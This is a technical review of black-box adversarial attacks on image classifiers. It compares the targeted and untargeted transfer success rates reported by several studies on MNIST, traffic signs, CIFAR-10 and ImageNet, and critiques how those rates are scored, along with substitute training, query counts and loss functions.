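|---|---|---|
| 300 | – | 7.36% (5.24–11.14%) |
| 600 | 85.81% (83.61–87.64%) | 11.52% (7.62–22.20%) |
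| 1,200 | 91.51% (90.89–92.81%) | 38.20% (32.73–42.38%) |
| 2,400 | 95.71% (95.13–96.39%) | 71.45% (64.39–75.62%) |
| 4,800 | 96.85% (96.31–97.33%) | 78.12% (74.36–82.14%) |

The last GTSRB row uses 4,800 queries, about 12% of the number of training images. The group's own limit is 10%, or 3,920 queries. The paper doesn't say how many queries it used for its final attack on GTSRB, so the 92.78% may also come from a run over the limit.

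More queries may not explain the whole rise in accuracy. Juuti and colleagues trained GTSRB substitutes on 430 seeds with no synthetic images. Agreement with the victim was 4.8% with the fixed training settings of Papernot and colleagues, and 32.0% after a search for better settings. Gao and colleagues used the same fixed learning rate and momentum, and their substitutes also started with very low accuracy. These early substitutes were probably undertrained. If so, later rounds helped partly by giving them more training.

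The GTSRB accuracies may also be too high, because the substitutes may have trained on some of the same physical signs they were later tested on. The group picked the seeds at random from the test set and measured accuracy on the rest of it. There are up to 30 photographs of each sign, so the 12,630 test images could show as few as 421 signs, and 300 random seeds would then show about half of them.

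### Success rates with one substitute and with several

The table gives the success rates for all the attacks. "Jacobian" and "linear" refer to how the group augmented the data for a single substitute.

| Goal | Attack | Substitute | MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | One-step FGSM | Jacobian | 5.80% | 9.48% |
| Untargeted | One-step FGSM | Linear | 24.55% | 32.66% |
| Targeted | C&W | Jacobian | 0% | 0% |
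| Targeted | C&W | Linear | 56.67% | 36.67% |
| Targeted | C&W | Linear, ensemble | 97.7% | 92.78% |

These figures don't measure the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks, because the two were run with different methods. The targeted rows come from a slow search that requires a confident result, and the untargeted rows come from a single gradient step. With linear augmentation, the targeted attack appears to do better than the untargeted one. The difference in goals can't explain this, because every image that receives its target label also counts as an untargeted success.

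The reported distortion raises another doubt about the untargeted rows. Gao and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.2$ for FGSM. On a GTSRB image with 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 values, a full step has an $L_2$ length of about 16.6, but the paper reports 2.37. Clipping at the edges of the pixel range could explain the difference only if it cancelled about 98% of the changes. A step of about 0.03 would also give 2.37. On MNIST, a full step would have a length of 5.6, and the paper reports 3.84. Clipping can plausibly explain that difference, since most pixels in a digit image are pure background.

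Targeted attacks on one substitute produced an average $L_2$ distortion of 3.87 on MNIST and 3.13 on GTSRB. Distortion grew as the group added substitutes, and they call balancing it against success a vital problem. The C&W search doesn't cap distortion, so it can keep enlarging the change until the combined substitutes favour the target by the required margin. Some of the gain from the ensemble may come from these larger changes. Liu and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by giving single-network images almost as much distortion as the ensemble images. The paper doesn't include the corresponding test, which would raise $\kappa$ for one substitute until its distortion matched the ensemble's.

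The experiments also don't test whether the shared gradient step helps. An attacker could let one substitute choose all the queries, train the other four on the same answers and attack all five, using the same number of queries. The experiments show that an ensemble attack works well on substitutes trained with shared data, but without that comparison they don't show that summing the gradients produced better data.

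Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker could in theory train any number of substitutes without further queries. The benefit would probably level off, because averaging only cancels errors that differ between substitutes, and these networks have similar architectures and all learn from the same few thousand images. If the queries miss part of the victim's decision boundary, all the substitutes are likely to be wrong there.

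### How many attempts lie behind the percentages

The paper doesn't report the number of targeted attempts, but its percentages suggest about 90 per architecture. With a single substitute on MNIST, the five architectures succeeded on 56.67%, 50.00%, 48.31%, 53.33% and 44.44% of attempts, which match 51/90, 45/90, 43/89, 48/90 and 40/90. Aiming one image of each digit at the nine other labels would also give 90 attempts, which fits the layout of the paper's example images.

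If each rate comes from about 90 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for 56.67% is about 46% to 66%. The true uncertainty would be wider, because nine attempts on the same digit are not independent. The 56.67% is also the best of the five results, which average 50.6%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the ensemble's improvement, because the interval for its 97.7% rate is roughly 92% to 99%.

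The 92.78% figure for the GTSRB ensemble must come from a number of attempts other than 90, because no count out of 90 gives that percentage. The smallest number of attempts that does is 97.

All the targeted figures are conditional success rates, so they leave out images that failed on the substitute. This probably makes little difference for a single substitute, because denominators of 89 and 90 would mean that almost every attempt had succeeded on it. The effect for the ensemble is unknown.

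### The Jacobian baseline

Targeted attacks using trained substitute models predate the work of Gao and colleagues, who claim to be the first to make targeted adversarial images this way. *ZOO* (2017), a paper on estimating the victim's gradient directly from queries, tested one on MNIST. It trained its substitute from 150 seeds with five rounds of Jacobian augmentation, which takes 4,800 queries if each round doubles the training set. In 900 targeted attempts, one-step FGSM succeeded on 7.48% and C&W on 26.74%. Juuti and colleagues published targeted results for trained substitutes in 2018.

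These earlier results also suggest that the baseline of zero is unrepresentative of the Jacobian method. If the method's true success rate were 10%, the chance of no successes in 90 independent attempts would be less than one in 10,000. Juuti and colleagues measured a targeted success rate of 41.1% for the method on GTSRB, although they used 110,880 queries.

The settings in *ZOO* favoured the attack. Its substitute had the same architecture as the victim, $\kappa$ was 20, and the average distortion was 5.27. By contrast, several choices may have weakened the baseline in the 2019 comparison:

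- **Step size.** The paper doesn't give the $\lambda$ used for the Jacobian method. If it was the same 0.4, two or three steps in one direction would push most pixels out of range. Papernot and colleagues had found that a larger step made their images transfer less well, above all when $\varepsilon$ was small. The 5.80% in the 2019 paper, at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, would fit that pattern.
- **Rounds.** Starting from 600 seeds, doubling uses up 4,800 queries after three augmentations. Papernot and colleagues ran six. They also alternated the sign of the step in some tests, and the 2019 paper doesn't mention doing so.
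- **Answers.** The Jacobian substitute learned from labels and the linear one from probability vectors. The comparison therefore changes two things at once, and the difference in success can't be credited to the augmentation alone.

Linear augmentation may well be better than the Jacobian method at a small query budget. The experiment doesn't show by how much, because others have gotten far better results with the Jacobian method.

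### Whether the substitute has to be accurate

The group attributes the baseline's failure to its low accuracy, which was about 80% on MNIST and, on GTSRB, roughly half that of linear augmentation. They conclude that a targeted attack through a trained substitute can succeed only if the substitute is highly accurate.

Their tables contain some support that they don't discuss. On MNIST, the five architectures rank in the same order by accuracy after 4,800 queries as by targeted success. If the two measures were unrelated, the rankings would match once in 120 times. But the accuracies span only about one percentage point, the confidence intervals for success all overlap, and the accuracies come from jointly trained substitutes while the attacks used single ones.

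Results from Juuti and colleagues count strongly against the conclusion. They counted all attempts, used iterated FGSM with a limit of 64/255, and spent over 100,000 queries on each substitute. "Random aiming" steers each new query towards a randomly chosen class:

| Dataset | How the attacker chose queries | Agreement with victim | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Jacobian | 95.1% | 10.6% |
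| MNIST | Random aiming | 97.9% | 39.3% |
| GTSRB | Jacobian | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| GTSRB | Random aiming | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB | Random colour shifts | 62.5% | 27.5% |

On GTSRB, a substitute that rarely agreed with the victim produced the target label in 41.1% of attempts, more than the 36.67% that Gao and colleagues obtained with a single substitute. The substitute with the highest agreement, 95.1% on MNIST, had the lowest targeted success rate, 10.6%. High agreement is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for targeted success, although a substitute that has learned nothing about the target class presumably can't guide an attack towards it.

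*Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2021) still assumes that better imitation means better attacks, and chooses substitutes for ten Android apps on that basis. Its untargeted attacks succeeded 66.60% of the time on average.

Gao and colleagues also conclude that the substitute's architecture has little influence, but they tried only small, similar convolutional networks. Juuti and colleagues varied the depth of both the victim and the substitute from one to five layers on MNIST, and 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs had lower untargeted transfer than the matched pair for the same victim. Two of those drops were under 1%, but most were large. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture therefore has a reason to train substitutes that differ more than those Gao and colleagues tried.

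### Detecting the queries

Even a small number of queries can reveal an attacker. Juuti and colleagues' detector measures how far each new image lies from the nearest earlier one with the same label, and raises an alarm when these distances stop following a bell curve. On MNIST, it detected the Jacobian attack after 120 queries, only 20 of which were synthetic.

Linear augmentation may be just as easy to detect, since it places every synthetic image at nearly the same distance from its seed. But a large step can also help hide an attack. At one setting, the detector missed the random-aiming attack on GTSRB because the attack's large steps produced distances like those between natural photographs. Gao and colleagues did not test their queries against a detector.

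### Later work on shared substitutes

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the 2019 results. The Beijing Institute of Technology's record of the paper lists 26 citations. Related work has continued on both parts of the method, the use of several substitutes and the choice of training data. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that larger substitute ensembles approximate the victim's gradient better. *Delving into Data* (2021) focuses on designing training data that makes attacks transfer better.

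*KOEnsAttack* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has no seed images and sees only labels. A generator produces images, and the attack then changes each one in several small steps to make two substitutes disagree about it. The victim's label must contradict at least one of them, so every such query corrects an error. Using a summed gradient doesn't guarantee this, because it can produce an image on which all the substitutes already agree with the victim.

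Their training rule also addresses the risk that substitutes taught by the same answers will make the same mistakes. Each network $S_1$ and $S_2$ learns to match the victim's label $V(x)$, and a further term penalises similarity in the rest of their outputs:

$$L = \text{CE}(S_1(x), V(x)) + \text{CE}(S_2(x), V(x)) + \lambda\,\big|\cos\big(M(S_1(x)),\, M(S_2(x))\big)\big|$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, $M$ removes the logit of the labelled class, and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty. Both networks should therefore give the same class the highest score but rank the others differently. Yang and colleagues argue that an image which fools two networks with such different boundaries is more likely to fool the victim too. They also store all earlier images and retrain on samples of them in later rounds, because a substitute trained only on the newest images can forget what it learned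 before. Algorithm 1 carries the same risk if each round trains only on the current set.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Yang and colleagues report 98.12% untargeted success with 4 million queries. Their attack scored 1.02 percentage points higher than DisGUIDE, an earlier attack with two substitutes, and used 6 million fewer queries. It used more than 800 times as many queries as the 2019 experiments, which used 4,800, but the two are not directly comparable because the 2019 attacker had several hundred real images and full probability vectors to learn from, and the victims had far fewer classes.

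## Measured gaps on MNIST and traffic signs

A fair comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks changes only the goal and keeps the victim, substitute, attack method and perturbation budget the same. Gao and colleagues' experiments did not do this, but several other studies came close on MNIST. The gaps in those studies range from almost 60 percentage points to none, and in a few cases the targeted attack did better.

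### Experiments that ran both goals

For *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Bhagoji, He and colleagues trained four networks, named A to D, on MNIST. All but D have convolutional layers. No pixel value could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each image received a random wrong label as its target. The group used 10,000 images for one-step attacks and 1,000 for iterated attacks, and counted every image, including those that failed on the substitute.

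Zhou and colleagues' DaST method trains a substitute on generated images. They used it to attack a local network with four convolutional layers and the example MNIST model on Microsoft's Azure platform. For each victim, they trained one substitute on probabilities and another on labels alone. Their iterated FGSM images had an average $L_2$ distortion of 4.6 to 4.9, close to the 4.6 to 4.8 that Bhagoji and colleagues report for a single substitute. Zhou and colleagues don't say how they picked the target labels.

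The hardest victim was an MNIST network that the Madry Lab had trained for a public contest on images altered by PGD, with changes of up to 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked it through one or three ordinary networks of the same architecture, using 1,000 images and random targets. They dropped the contest's limit of 0.3 per pixel. Their main attack, EAD, adds a second penalty to the C&W objective:

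$$c \cdot g(x') + \beta\,\|x' - x\|_1 + \|x' - x\|_2^2$$

The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and penalising it favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many.

The table also includes pairs from Juuti and colleagues and from *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*. The attack is iterated FGSM unless the row lists another. The ratio is the untargeted rate divided by the targeted rate.

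| Dataset | Study | Victim and substitute | Untargeted | Targeted | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Bhagoji and colleagues | A, from B, one-step FGSM | 66.3% | 18.3% | 48.0 | 3.6 |
| MNIST | Bhagoji and colleagues | A, from B | 89.8% | 54.5% | 35.3 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | Bhagoji and colleagues | A, from B and C | 95.0% | 76.7% | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| MNIST | Bhagoji and colleagues | A, from B, C and D | 73.5% | 74.6% | −1.1 | 1.0 |
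| MNIST | Bhagoji and colleagues | A, gradient estimated by queries | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | Zhou and colleagues | Local, trained on probabilities | 96.4% | 57.2% | 39.1 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | Zhou and colleagues | Local, trained on labels | 64.6% | 29.2% | 35.4 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | Zhou and colleagues | Azure, trained on probabilities | 96.4% | 50.2% | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | Zhou and colleagues | Azure, trained on labels | 98.4% | 71.2% | 27.2 | 1.4 |
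| MNIST | Sharma and Chen | Robust, from one network, PGD | 99.7% | 41.2% | 58.5 | 2.4 |
| MNIST | Sharma and Chen | Robust, from three networks, PGD | 99.9% | 68.5% | 31.4 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | Sharma and Chen | Robust, from one network, EAD, $\kappa = 50$ | 81.0% | 67.2% | 13.8 | 1.2 |
| MNIST | Sharma and Chen | Robust, from three networks, EAD, $\kappa = 50$ | 99.6% | 98.5% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | Juuti and colleagues | Jacobian substitute | 57.4% | 12.2% | 45.2 | 4.7 |
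| GTSRB | Juuti and colleagues | Jacobian substitute | over 98% | 59.3% | over 38 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bhagoji and colleagues | ResNet-32, from a wider ResNet | 99.0% | 71.8% | 27.2 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bhagoji and colleagues | Small convolutional network, from the same ResNet | 33.7% | 5.1% | 28.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Zhou and colleagues | VGG-16, trained on labels | 28.4% | 15.3% | 13.2 | 1.9 |
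| CIFAR-10 | *Explore the vulnerability* (2025) | DaST rerun, trained on labels | 11.9% | 3.7% | 8.2 | 3.2 |

The gap between untargeted and targeted success rates can rank differently in percentage points than as a ratio. For the two CIFAR-10 models that Bhagoji and colleagues attacked, the gaps in points were almost equal, but the untargeted attack was 1.4 times as successful as the targeted one on the first model and 6.6 times as successful on the second.

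### One step or many

With one-step FGSM, most of the gap between untargeted and targeted success already exists on Model B, which supplied the gradients. The attack made Model B misclassify 84.7% of images but produced the target label on only 29.6%, a gap of 55 points. On Model A, the victim, the gap was 48 points. Iterated FGSM succeeded on every image on Model B for both goals, so its 35-point gap on Model A comes entirely from transfer.

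A large one-step gap therefore mainly shows that a single step is a poor way to reach a chosen label. The gap for iterated attacks better measures how much harder targeted attacks are to transfer than untargeted ones. The two gaps also differ on CIFAR-10. On ResNet-32, using ten steps instead of one raised the targeted transfer rate from 15.8% to 71.8% and the untargeted rate from 74.5% to 99.0%, which narrowed the gap from 58.7 to 27.2 percentage points.

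### More substitutes, and a gap that reverses

Adding Model C to Model B as a substitute raised the targeted attack's success rate on Model A by 22 points and the untargeted attack's by 5. Adding Model D as well lowered the untargeted success rate to 73.5%, just below the targeted rate. An attacker who wanted any misclassification would have done slightly better with the targeted attack.

Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that Model D's very different architecture gives it very different gradients. The loss function probably matters too. They averaged the substitutes' cross-entropy losses, which in an untargeted attack gives the most weight to whichever network is already fooled. Model D is easy to fool, since one-step FGSM using its own gradient succeeds on 98.3% of images. With a logit-difference loss, which lacks this weighting, the same three substitutes produced untargeted attacks that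 succeeded against Model A on 94.4% of images and targeted attacks that succeeded on 66.1%, so the gap returned to 28 points.

Using three substitutes instead of one cut the PGD gap on the robust victim from 58.5 points to 31.4 and the EAD gap from 13.8 to 1.1. These substitutes had the same architecture as the victim, which an attacker would not normally know, and the images were heavily altered.

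### Using the victim's own gradient

An attacker who receives probabilities can avoid transfer altogether by estimating the victim's gradient. Bhagoji and colleagues did this with finite differences. For each pixel $i$ they sent two images, one with the pixel slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, and computed

$$\frac{h(x + \delta e_i) - h(x - \delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

where $h$ is the loss or the probability under study, $\delta$ is the size of the change and $e_i$ selects the pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each gradient costs 1,568 queries and 40 steps cost 62,720. With the logit difference as $h$, both goals succeeded on nearly every image. The gap on undefended MNIST networks is thus almost entirely a cost of not having the victim's gradient.

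With cross-entropy, the same method reversed the gap on Model A, scoring 100.0% in the targeted attack and 75.0% in the untargeted one. The group notes that changing one pixel often leaves the probability unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero. This probably affects the untargeted attack more, because it tracks the true label's probability, which starts near 1, where rounding hides tiny changes. The targeted attack tracks the target label's probability, which starts near 0, where rounding still preserves changes that small.

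A defence can restore the gap between untargeted and targeted success rates even when the attacker can query the model. Against a ResNet-32 trained on FGSM images from CIFAR-10, a lower-query version of the attack, which estimates the gradient along 400 directions, succeeded on 97% of untargeted attempts and 72% of targeted ones.

### Unequal distortion

C&W and EAD search for a small change without a fixed limit, so targeted images usually end up more distorted. In the three-network EAD test at $\kappa = 50$, the average $L_2$ distortion was 7.7 for targeted images and 5.8 for untargeted ones. The gap is only 1.1 points partly because the targeted attack changed the images more.

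Zhou and colleagues report a more extreme case on CIFAR-10. Their C&W attack through a substitute trained on probabilities succeeded on 13.5% of untargeted attempts and 26.5% of targeted ones. The targeted images had 2.7 times as much distortion, so the higher success rate doesn't show that targeted attacks transfer better.

The PGD rows for the robust victim have the opposite problem. Sharma and Chen raised the budget until success peaked. With three substitutes, the peak came at 0.8 for untargeted attacks and 0.6 for targeted ones. Bhagoji and colleagues stopped at 0.4 because a budget of 0.5 can turn any image solid grey. An untargeted success rate of 99.9% at 0.8 is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the victim, since a person might not recognise the digit either. EAD also changed some pixels by their full range, but its images had much smaller $L_1$ and $L_2$ distortions and looked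 cleaner.

### Labels or probabilities

Zhou and colleagues nearly doubled the targeted success rate against their local victim by training the substitute on the victim's probabilities instead of its labels. The untargeted rate rose by half. The gap between the two rates grew from 35.4 to 39.1 points, but the ratio of untargeted to targeted success fell from 2.2 to 1.7. A substitute trained on the victim's own 60,000 training images scored 85.7% untargeted and 37.8% targeted, which is 11 and 19 points lower than the substitute trained on the victim's probabilities for generated images.

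On Azure, both targeted and untargeted attacks worked better with labels than with probabilities. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to a very simple victim, whose own accuracy was 91.93%. The substitute trained on labels was also more accurate than the one trained on probabilities, at 90.75% against 79.35%, although it had been less accurate on the local victim. The label-only attack needed 20 million queries to converge, ten times as many as the attack that used probabilities.

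The paper gives two figures for targeted one-step FGSM on the local victim, 20.45% and 23.93%. The second is more likely to be right because it matches the reported improvement of 11.83 points over a 12.10% baseline. The first is identical to the result for a smaller substitute.

DaST's success rates may also be hard to reproduce. *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-Box Adversarial Attack* criticises such methods for convergence failures and model collapse. The 2025 rerun on CIFAR-10 had much lower targeted and untargeted success rates than the original, although it allowed only 150,000 queries and its definition of targeted success is unclear.

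### Traffic signs

Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, attacked MNIST and GTSRB classifiers using a substitute built without querying them. They trained the substitute on 100 labelled digits or 150 labelled signs, with another 50 digits or 100 signs for validation, and shrank the signs to 28×28 greyscale images. The attacks altered between 2.5% and 20% of the maximum number of pixels. The attacked classifiers included the group's own networks and classifiers they trained on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms.

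Untargeted images transferred better than targeted ones, and transfer was generally higher on digits than on signs. It was relatively low on Amazon's traffic-sign classifier, especially for targeted images. The paper plots these rates and gives only two in its text, both for targeted images on the group's own MNIST network: 66% with 10% of the pixels altered and 78% with 20%.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that Amazon's model was hard to steer because it classified only 72.81% of clean signs correctly. The type of model may be another reason. Amazon's platform trained a logistic regression for Papernot and colleagues, and if it did so again, a convolutional substitute would have been a bad match.

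The size of the gap is uncertain for two reasons. The group sent only images that had already fooled the substitute, so the rates are conditional on that success. The two attacks also used different searches. The untargeted attack chose all its pixels from one gradient, while the targeted attack chose one pixel at a time and computed a new gradient after each. The targeted attack transferred less well despite its more careful search, so equal searches might have produced a larger gap.

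In Juuti and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, switching from Jacobian queries to random colour shifts widened the gap between untargeted and targeted success rates from over 38 points to over 88. The untargeted rate was so close to its maximum that changing the substitute barely affected it.

### One set of counts, several scores

The same images can produce very different gaps depending on how the researcher scores them. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images towards chosen labels and, separately, alters the same 1,000 to get any wrong label:

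| Invented counts | Untargeted images | Targeted images |
|---|---|---|
| Reached their goal on the substitute | 900 | 800 |
| Reached it on both the substitute and the victim | 765 | 320 |
| Reached it on the victim only | 35 | 10 |
| Received another wrong label from the victim | – | 340 |

The untargeted misclassification rate is (765 + 35)/1,000 = 80%, and the matching rate is (320 + 10)/1,000 = 33%. The conditional success rates are 765/900 = 85% and 320/800 = 40%. If the researcher counts any wrong label as a success for the targeted images too, their misclassification rate is (330 + 340)/1,000 = 67%. These scores allow at least four comparisons:

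| Untargeted score | Targeted score | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification, 80% | Matching, 33% | 47 | 2.4 |
| Conditional, 85% | Conditional, 40% | 45 | 2.1 |
| Misclassification, 80% | Conditional, 40% | 40 | 2.0 |
| Misclassification, 80% | Misclassification, 67% | 13 | 1.2 |

The first two rows are consistent comparisons, but they measure different things. The third row mixes two denominators, and the fourth does not show most of the difficulty of making the classifier predict a target class.

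Conditional rates can be very misleading when an attack rarely succeeds on the substitute. If only 200 of the 1,000 targeted images had received their target label from the substitute, and 160 of those had also received it from the victim, the conditional rate would be 80%, but the matching rate could be as low as 16%.

Requiring higher confidence can widen the gap between targeted and untargeted success. With three substitutes, Sharma and Chen raised EAD's confidence parameter $\kappa$ from 50 to 70 and saw targeted success fall from 98.5% to 67.2%, while untargeted success stayed above 99%. With one substitute, the same change raised targeted success from 67.2% to 82.7%. Plausibly, the search often failed to find an image that gave the chosen label a logit lead of 70 on all three networks at once. If so, a success rate computed only over images for which the search succeeded would have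 excluded those failures.

### Images the victim already gets wrong

In the invented example, suppose the victim had mislabelled 50 of the 1,000 images before any attack. These images count as untargeted successes if they are still mislabelled afterwards. Excluding them lowers the untargeted rate from 80% to 750/950, or 78.9%. If 15 of the 50 had reached their targets, the exclusion changes the matching rate only slightly, to 315/950, or 33.2%.

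The effect is larger when the victim classifier is less accurate. The small CIFAR-10 network that Bhagoji and colleagues attacked is 81.4% accurate, so it mislabels about 19% of clean images. The one-step untargeted transfer attack had a success rate of 37.4%. If every initially mislabeled image stayed mislabeled, the attack fooled the network on only about 23% of the images it had classified correctly. The group describes this alternative of counting only initially correct images and finds that it makes little difference for accurate classifiers.

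Zhou and colleagues run untargeted tests only on images that the victim classified correctly, and targeted tests on all images except those that already had the target label. The two rates therefore have slightly different denominators on Azure, where about 8% of clean images were misclassified.

### Which wrong label the attacker wants

Carlini and Wagner's distances suggest that the choice of target can matter as much as the choice of attack. Suppose an untargeted attack succeeds on 90% of images, and a targeted attack on the same model succeeds on 60% when aimed at the nearest wrong label, 20% on average over random labels, and 5% when aimed at the least likely label. The gap between untargeted and targeted success is then 30, 70 or 85 percentage points, and the ratio is 1.5, 4.5 or 18.

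Bhagoji and colleagues ran a simple attack that illustrates the difference between near and random targets. It uses no gradient and moves each pixel according to the average images of two classes:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\mu_t - \mu_y)$$

Here $\mu_y$ and $\mu_t$ are the average images of the true class $y$ and the class $t$ that the attacker aims at. In the untargeted version, $t$ was the class whose average was closest to that of the true class. In the targeted version, $t$ was chosen at random. With the same step size, switching from the untargeted to the targeted version lowered success from 44.8% to 15.0% on Model A and from 97.1% to 59.8% on Model D. Some of the drop comes from scoring, because the untargeted version counts any wrong label as a success.

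On Model D, this crude attack reached randomly chosen target classes more often than iterated transfer from Model B, which succeeded 36.4% of the time. The attack works on MNIST because the classes differ enough in average shape. On CIFAR-10, it reached the target class on 1% to 3% of images.

### How many labels there are

If an attack had no control over the label, the ratio would be about 9 on CIFAR-10 and 42 on GTSRB, because it depends on the number of classes. The small CIFAR-10 network's ratio of 6.6 is close to 9, which suggests that the attack had little control over the label. The same ratio on GTSRB would suggest considerable control.

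Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked a commercial content-moderation model from Clarifai, which has five labels: safe, suggestive, explicit, drug and gore. With 192 queries, and changing each pixel value by at most 32 out of 255, they got the model to change a photograph's label from "drug" to "safe" with a confidence of 0.96. A change to "gore" would also have counted as a success for an untargeted attack, but it would not have got the picture past the filter.

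Hosseini and colleagues trained classifiers with an extra "NULL" label for rejecting suspicious images. The more an image is altered, the more probable this label becomes. They counted a NULL answer as a failure for both targeted and untargeted attacks, and transfer on MNIST fell to zero for both. On GTSRB, it was near zero when the attack changed a few pixels and below 10% when it changed all of them slightly. If they had counted NULL as a wrong label, many of the rejected images would have been untargeted successes.

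## Losses, iterations and image transformations for targeted attacks

Targeted attacks on digit classifiers were only slightly harder than untargeted ones once the attacker could estimate the victim's own gradient, but early targeted attacks on photographs through a single substitute barely worked. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes a team that ran ten-iteration targeted attacks on single networks for 1,000 images and found success rates close to zero on other networks. Later work attributed much of this failure to the cross-entropy loss and the small number of iterations, both carried over from untargeted attacks.

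### Why cross-entropy stalls

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss $J(x', t)$ with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i$ for every label except the target, and for the target it is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial Z_t} = p_t - 1$$

Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, point out that this shrinks towards zero as the substitute becomes confident in the target label. The stop sign that the attacker wants classified as "speed limit 80" shows how fast. The first two rows use the logits from the earlier example, and the last two continue the attack:

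| Logits: stop, no entry, speed limit 80 | Target's probability | Gradient under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 4.2% | −0.958 |
| 2, 3, 2.5 | 30.7% | −0.693 |
| 0, 1, 6 | 99.1% | −0.009 |
| 0, 1, 11 | 99.994% | −0.00006 |

By the last row, the gradient of the loss with respect to the target's logit is about 15,000 times smaller than at the start. The substitute now gives the target label a probability of almost 1, but the victim may still score another label higher.

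In an untargeted attack, the same formula helps the attacker, because the gradient grows as the attack succeeds instead of shrinking as it does in a targeted attack. The gradient with respect to the true label's logit has size $1 - p_y$, so it is 0.01 when the network gives the true label a probability of 99% and 0.99 once that probability has fallen to 1%.

This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks that step along the sign of the gradient move just as far when the gradient is tiny. Li and colleagues blame momentum, the running total of earlier gradients. In a test on only ten images, they found that successive perturbations became nearly parallel over 20 iterations. They argued that the attack then keeps pushing in an old direction instead of moving toward the target class, and called this "noise curing". Rounding may also matter in long attacks. In single-precision arithmetic,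 once the other labels' combined probability drops below about 3 in 100 million, the computer rounds $p_t$ to 1 and the target's entry in the gradient becomes exactly zero.

Cross-entropy also affects the direction of the step. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x J = (1 - p_t)\left(\sum_{i \neq t} \frac{p_i}{1 - p_t}\,\nabla_x Z_i \;-\; \nabla_x Z_t\right)$$

Taking the sign removes the shrinking factor in front but leaves the sum inside the brackets. Because of that sum, part of the perturbation goes toward lowering the scores of the labels that rank next on the substitute, and the labels that rank next on the victim may be different.

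### Po+Trip

Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a distance that gets steeper near its goal. They divide the logits by the sum of their absolute values to get a point $u$, and represent the target label by a point $v$ with 0.9999 in position $t$ and zeros elsewhere. The attack then minimises the Poincaré distance between them:

$$d(u, v) = \text{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|u - v\|_2^2}{(1 - \|u\|_2^2)(1 - \|v\|_2^2)}\right)$$

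This distance belongs to a curved geometry inside a ball of radius 1, where lengths grow without limit towards the surface. The distance from the centre rises at a rate of 2.7 at radius 0.5 and about 100 at radius 0.99. But with a thousand labels, the target's logit is usually a small part of the sum, so $u$ may stay far from the surface. That would fit the group's measurement, in which the distance's gradient grew only mildly while the cross-entropy gradient shrank.

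The second part, a triplet loss, pushes the image away from its true label $y$. Their formula uses angles between vectors, but for single labels it reduces to

$$\max\left(\frac{|Z_y| - |Z_t|}{\|Z\|_2} + 0.007,\; 0\right)$$

It therefore stops acting once the target's logit leads the true label's by a small margin.

The group tested the attack on six ordinary ImageNet networks, holding out each in turn and attacking the other five with 20 iterations and a budget of 16/255. With randomly resized inputs and cross-entropy loss, the held-out network assigned the target label to 29.1% of images. The Poincaré distance raised this to 35.9%, and adding the triplet loss raised it to 38.0%. Most of the gain came from the distance. The triplet loss mainly reduced a side effect of using the distance alone, which had left more images with their correct label.

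### The logit loss and hundreds of iterations

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, tried something much simpler. Their loss is the target's logit with its sign reversed:

$$L = -Z_t(x')$$

Its gradient with respect to $Z_t$ is always −1, however confident the substitute becomes, and it ignores the other labels. They also let the attack run for 300 iterations, when most earlier targeted work had stopped at 20 or fewer. The table gives targeted success after 20, 100 and 300 iterations with ResNet-50 as the substitute and a budget of 16/255:

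| Victim | Iterations | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 20 | 26.9% | 26.7% | 29.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100 | 39.4% | 53.0% | 63.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 300 | 42.6% | 54.7% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 20 | 17.3% | 18.8% | 24.0% |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 27.3% | 34.2% | 55.7% |
| VGG-16 | 300 | 30.4% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | 20 | 2.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Inception v3 | 100 | 3.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% |
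| Inception v3 | 300 | 4.1% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

After 20 iterations, the success rates for the three losses were within seven points of each other on every victim. After 300, the logit loss's success rate was about 30 points higher than cross-entropy's on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. *Logit Margin Matters* repeated the logit attack five times and obtained average success rates of 71.8%, 62.4% and 10.9% after 300 iterations, so the result replicated well. Running more iterations is practical, since 100 took about a second per image.

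Stopping early can also reverse the ranking of two losses. In a test like Li and colleagues' own, where each victim was held out from a group of similar networks, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 iterations but lost 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.

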